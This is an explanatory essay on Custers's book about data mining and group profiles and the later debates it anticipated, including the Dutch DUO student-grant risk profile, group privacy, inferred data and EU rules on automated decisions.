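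According to Custers's summary of the experiments, such techniques can greatly reduce discrimination, and the models lose some accuracy but remain very accurate. How much the lost accuracy matters depends on the data. In the loan example, the postcode rule agrees with 59% of the officers' decisions, and approving everyone agrees with 55%. The four-point drop does not hurt the bank, because it only means copying prejudiced decisions less faithfully. Calders and Žliobaitė distinguish subjective labels like these decisions from objective ones, such as whether a customer repaid. If a correction makes a model worse at predicting actual repayment, the bank loses money, and someone has to decide how much loss to accept for the sake of fairness.

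The project also came to focus on how organisations use data and on holding them responsible afterwards, rather than on limiting access in advance. Rules such as "select before you collect" try to restrict access, but people can copy data easily and many databases are linked. Both cryptographic remedies of 2004 had taken the earlier approach of limiting what people can find out. The concluding chapter of the 2013 volume lists access controls, anonymity and purpose specification among the measures that increasingly fail.

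Accountability also has limits, because it often comes after the harm and an auditor needs a standard by which to judge what an organisation has done. Correcting algorithms likewise requires someone to name the groups that deserve protection, which is feasible for gender or ethnicity but not for every group defined by a combination of cars and dogs. Vedder's 2018 proposal includes impact assessments and reports to authorities that would cover more than personal data and include ethicists as well as lawyers. He regards transparency as only the beginning. An insurer could publish its rule against harbour residents and continue to apply it unless the law prohibited that use.

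## Which later debates on algorithmic decisions did the book anticipate?

Custers's book raises problems that later became central to debates about proxy discrimination, group privacy and inferred data. Other scholars had described several of these problems before 2004, so the book deserves credit mainly for combining and developing them.

### Predecessors and early readers

By 1999 Vedder had already introduced the concepts of de-individualisation, distributive and non-distributive profiles, and categorical privacy. Herman Tavani argued the same year that existing privacy theories and data protection rules did not deal adequately with data mining. In 2001 the legal scholar Lee Bygrave analysed the 1995 directive's rule on wholly automated decisions, and suggested that such a decision might not break the rule if the person affected never invoked it. Tal Zarsky, who later joined Custers's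 2009 project, wrote that data mining lets users find answers to questions they did not know to ask. He also warned of an "autonomy trap", in which companies use profiles to steer people who do not know the profiles exist.

The book was therefore more original in how it used its concepts than in the concepts themselves. It examined in detail one field in which group profiles are indispensable, and considered legal and cryptographic remedies together. It also used the short name "masking" for a trick that Vedder had described in 1998.

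Mireille Hildebrandt, a Dutch legal scholar who worked on profiling for FIDIS, was an early reader of the book. She cited pages 56 to 58 for the claim that data mining produces a new type of knowledge, because the hypothesis emerges during the search. She also credited Custers with the points about masking and the near impossibility of deleting old records, which confirms that both were in the 2004 text. But she drew a different practical conclusion, that people need legal and technical tools to see which profiles might affect them, because hiding personal data does little against a profile built from other people's data.

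Elsewhere the influence is harder to establish. In a report on homes and streets full of sensors, FIDIS uses the idea of masking without naming Custers in the passage. It adds that almost any data could become sensitive in such places, since food purchases, for example, can reveal a person's religion. FIDIS's *Implications of profiling practices on democracy* explains that organisations may apply a group profile to people it does not necessarily fit, because part of the profile probably does. That idea could have come from Vedder as easily as from Custers.

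The same volume contains a sceptical FIDIS reply to Hildebrandt and others. Its author argues that profiles have consequences only when someone uses them, and serious ones probably only when the use is to decide a request that is vital to a person. Stigmatisation is a counterexample, since it needs no decision. But the author also asks for convincing examples and figures on the actual harm, which was reasonable because the examples linking red cars to colon cancer and terriers to an incurable disease were invented.

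### Proxy discrimination and the Dutch student grant

The best-known later account of proxies is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. They explain how an employer's algorithm can disadvantage a protected group through the outcome it predicts, the examples it learns from and the characteristics it considers. They also describe a problem of proxies, in which a characteristic both predicts good work and reveals group membership. They reserve "masking" for deliberate concealment, while Custers uses the term more generally for the use of a trivial indicator. Barocas and Selbst doubt that American employment law would stop an accurate model, since an employer can defend a practice that harms one group more than others by showing a business need for it. This resembles Custers's concern about profiles that are reliable but unjust.

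Between 2012 and June 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs) used a risk profile to decide which students to check for misuse of a grant for those living away from their parents. It gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents scored higher. Staff chose whom to investigate from the list, and an outside firm visited the students' homes or questioned their neighbours. If DUO concluded that a student did not live at the registered address, it reclaimed money and could impose a fine.

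Journalists reported in June 2023 that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background, and the minister stopped the selection immediately. DUO had not used ethnicity, so the claim could not be tested with its own records. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing prejudice") therefore used figures from Statistics Netherlands, which had data on where students and their parents were born. To protect privacy, Statistics Netherlands supplied only totals for 1,401 groups of students, covering more than 300,000 grant recipients. The auditors tracked the proportions from one stage of the process to the next.

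| Students in 2014 | Non-European migration background |
|---|---|
| Everyone who received the grant | 22.0% |
| Students whom the profile rated high risk | 36.0% |
| Students whom staff selected for a check | 63.2% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, and 6.2 times as likely to be among the 2,810 whom staff selected (about 3.2% compared with 0.5%). They were also three times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse. These figures cover the whole population, so sampling error cannot explain the differences.

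Type of education and distance from the parents' home produced the bias in the profile. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of grant recipients at the lowest levels of vocational education, compared with 13.2% at universities. They also made up more than 40% of students living within a kilometre of their parents, compared with 11.1% of those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset these effects, because students with a non-European background were older on average and the profile gave older students lower scores.

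However, the profile was not the main cause of the disparity. Among students it rated high risk, staff were still 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and notes that work instructions can also have this effect. For example, staff did not send inspectors to student houses, and they checked whether a student was registered with relatives. The auditors did not investigate how much each instruction contributed.

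The 2019 figures suggest that the profile mattered even less. That year, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating (0.9 times as likely), yet staff selected them 3.6 times as often. This is partly because the profile gave no rating when the parents' address was unknown, which was common among students who had migrated themselves. Children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories.

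DUO's own results could have hidden the problem. Suppose two groups of 10,000 students each have a misuse rate of 5%. If inspectors check 600 students from one group and 100 from the other, they will find about 30 cases in the first and 5 in the second. Someone who looked only at the confirmed cases would think the first group cheated six times as often. The auditors call this a magnifying-glass effect. DUO's random samples were too small for them to determine whether misuse was actually more common in either group.

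The case is a weaker test of Custers's argument than it first appears, because people wrote the scoring rules, so data mining did not discover the proxies, and because the profile was inaccurate. The Dutch education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) reported in a November 2024 letter, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* ("Next steps"), that age and education predicted misuse too poorly to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. The government could therefore condemn the profile without deciding whether an accurate one would have been acceptable.

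The legal consequences went further than the 2004 analysis would suggest. In October 2024 a Dutch court excluded the evidence from one home visit because the selection had been discriminatory, and the minister then decided to reverse the fines and repayment demands against about 10,000 students. The Dutch trade publication Computable reports that the data protection authority also found the processing of students' data unlawful because nothing justified the indirect discrimination. Data protection law could cover this group profile because DUO had applied it to identifiable students.

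In April 2026 the minister accepted that the state was liable for the damage. According to the Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), the risk-based method had selected almost 25,000 students for home visits. The government will offer €500 each to about 12,000 people who were visited but not penalised, and €2,000 plus interest each to about 10,000 who were penalised. It accepts that some of the money will go to people who did misuse the grant, because it can no longer rely on the evidence against them.

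One gap that Custers described remained open. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government noted that the general equal treatment act does not cover type of education. A vocational student of Dutch descent could be misjudged in the same way as a classmate with Moroccan parents, but only the classmate could complain of indirect discrimination based on origin. The compensation scheme avoids this distinction by paying students regardless of background.

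Researchers have also tried to detect such bias when data on origin are unavailable. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues divided 214,599 students from 2014 into clusters using only DUO's three criteria. Their software repeatedly split the cluster in which high-risk ratings varied most. In the three resulting clusters, 3%, 19% and 50% of students were rated high-risk, and an estimated 10%, 17% and 41%, respectively, had a non-European background.

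The ranking is the same, but the method was likely to find differences in risk ratings because DUO had calculated the ratings from the same three criteria. Only the figures from Statistics Netherlands showed that these differences corresponded to origin. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the tool as a starting point for human experts, who must decide whether a difference is discriminatory.

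### Can a group have privacy?

Unlike the DUO students, many groups that data mining creates have no recognised ground for complaint, and the government could not trace most of their members. *Group Privacy* (2017), edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, considers whether a group can need protection even when nobody identifies its members. Taylor is particularly concerned with mobile phone data in poorer countries. An armed force that can see where a group of displaced people is moving could attack them without knowing their names.

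Vedder's categorical privacy protects the individual members of a group. Floridi goes further and argues that the group itself can have a right to privacy. An obvious objection is that red-car owners are a group only because an analyst decided to sort people by car. Floridi replies that analysts do design groups for a purpose, but that such groups can still have rights. The reply has some force, because an insurer that treats red-car owners as a group can hardly deny that the group exists. But it leaves open who would exercise the right.

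In *Two Concepts of Group Privacy*, Michele Loi and Markus Christen (2020) distinguish information that group members share in confidence from inferences that outsiders draw about people with a common feature. A patients' support group can keep its members' conversations private. But an epidemiologist who compares smokers with non-smokers betrays no confidence, and the inference may save lives. If smokers as a group had a general right to prevent such inferences, they could have blocked the discovery that smoking causes lung cancer. Vedder's preference for regulating how inferences are used avoids this difficulty.

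Even a right covering all data about groups of people might be too narrow. Vedder pointed out in 2018 that data that are not about people can still affect them in questionable ways. For instance, an insurer could use air measurements to avoid residents of the harbour without seeing anyone's medical records.

### When a profile becomes data

In the book, a profile is knowledge extracted from data. *Profiling as inferred data* (Custers, 2018) describes how that knowledge can itself become data. When an organisation assigns a profile's result to a person, the result becomes inferred data, meaning data derived from other data instead of coming from the person. Another organisation can then use it to build a new profile.

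Inferred data can fill gaps in a database or help to check doubtful entries, but it can also amplify errors. Custers gives the example of an insurer that sets premiums using people's incomes and credit scores that a data broker has added. If the broker calculated the scores partly from income, income affects the premium twice.

Suppose the insurer adds €1 to the premium for every €1,000 an applicant's income is below €40,000, and €1 for every point the credit score is below 700. The broker deducts two points from the score for every €1,000 the income is below €40,000. If a clerk records an income of €40,000 as €30,000, the applicant pays €10 extra because of the income and €20 because of the score. The error costs three times as much as it would without the score.

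A good statistician could avoid some of this by choosing both weights together so that the premiums match people's actual claims, but that would not correct the clerk's mistake. The low score would even look like evidence of the low income, although both come from the same wrong figure.

Custers calls such effects positive feedback loops, but counting income twice is not yet a loop. It becomes one if, for example, the higher premium causes the applicant to miss a payment, which lowers next year's score and raises the premium again. Custers warns that reuse could entrench inequality and push people into categories that are hard to leave. The chapter is a short "provocation" without measurements, so it does not show how common or how large these effects are. DUO's checks could have started a loop if the agency had trained a new profile on the cases it had found, because the groups it checked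 more often would have seemed riskier.

The idea of feedback predates 2018, when Custers cited the 2013 chapter on self-fulfilling prophecies. The 2018 text adds a description of how one organisation's profile becomes another's input.

People can do little to check these inferences. Custers argues that they would need the algorithm, the weight it gave to their data, and the data of everyone else in the analysis. He adds that few scholars think the law requires organisations to disclose all this. Someone who wants an inference corrected has to show that it is wrong, which is impossible without the same information. The right to take one's data to another company covers data that people provided or that a company observed, but not data it inferred. A company could also delete the original data and keep only the inferences. Custers returned to these rights with Helena Vrabec in *Tell Me Something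 New* (2024), an article on how they apply to inferred data and profiles.

Custers's 2018 explanation relies on secrecy and lack of access. Later debates have also been about models that their own makers cannot interpret, a problem that disclosure alone would not solve. Soon after the book appeared, FIDIS warned that a neural network, a model that learns numerical weights from examples, produces results without explicit reasoning.

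### What the law covers in December 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 directive in 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

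The EU's Court of Justice made it much harder in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 for an organisation to argue that a credit score is only preparation for somebody else's decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency, and the case began when a bank refused someone a loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same would probably apply to a risk score for harbour residents if the insurer that buys it nearly always follows it. If the insurer's staff seriously consider other evidence, Article 22 may still not apply.

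The court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides what the customer may see. This partly addresses Custers's complaint of 2018. The customer still cannot test the inference against everyone else's data, but an independent body can examine material the company would otherwise keep secret.

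Masking has also become riskier. In 2022 the same court held that the special protection for sensitive data also covers information that reveals something sensitive indirectly, such as a partner's name, which can indicate a person's sexual orientation. An insurer that used car colour to infer an applicant's health might therefore be processing health data. It is less clear whether the ruling applies when the colour only raises a probability from, say, 6% to 12%.

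The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates some of the uses that worried Custers. It bans certain kinds of social scoring, and it bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It also classifies AI as high-risk when it is used to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, or to judge creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. Developers of these systems must check their data for bias and make human oversight possible, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

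The Act also lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. That eases the conflict between data protection and anti-discrimination, although Holstege and colleagues note that it is still unclear how the exception fits with the GDPR. They also list the Act among the laws that prohibit profiling like DUO's, but this is doubtful because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and DUO's scoring system seems to fit that description. An insurer's rule to refuse one postcode, if written by a person, might fall outside the Act for the same reason.

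The GDPR, like the directive it replaced, does not apply to anonymous data. An insurer can therefore still buy the table of disease rates for the harbour, and the residents gain rights only when the insurer applies a figure to one of them.
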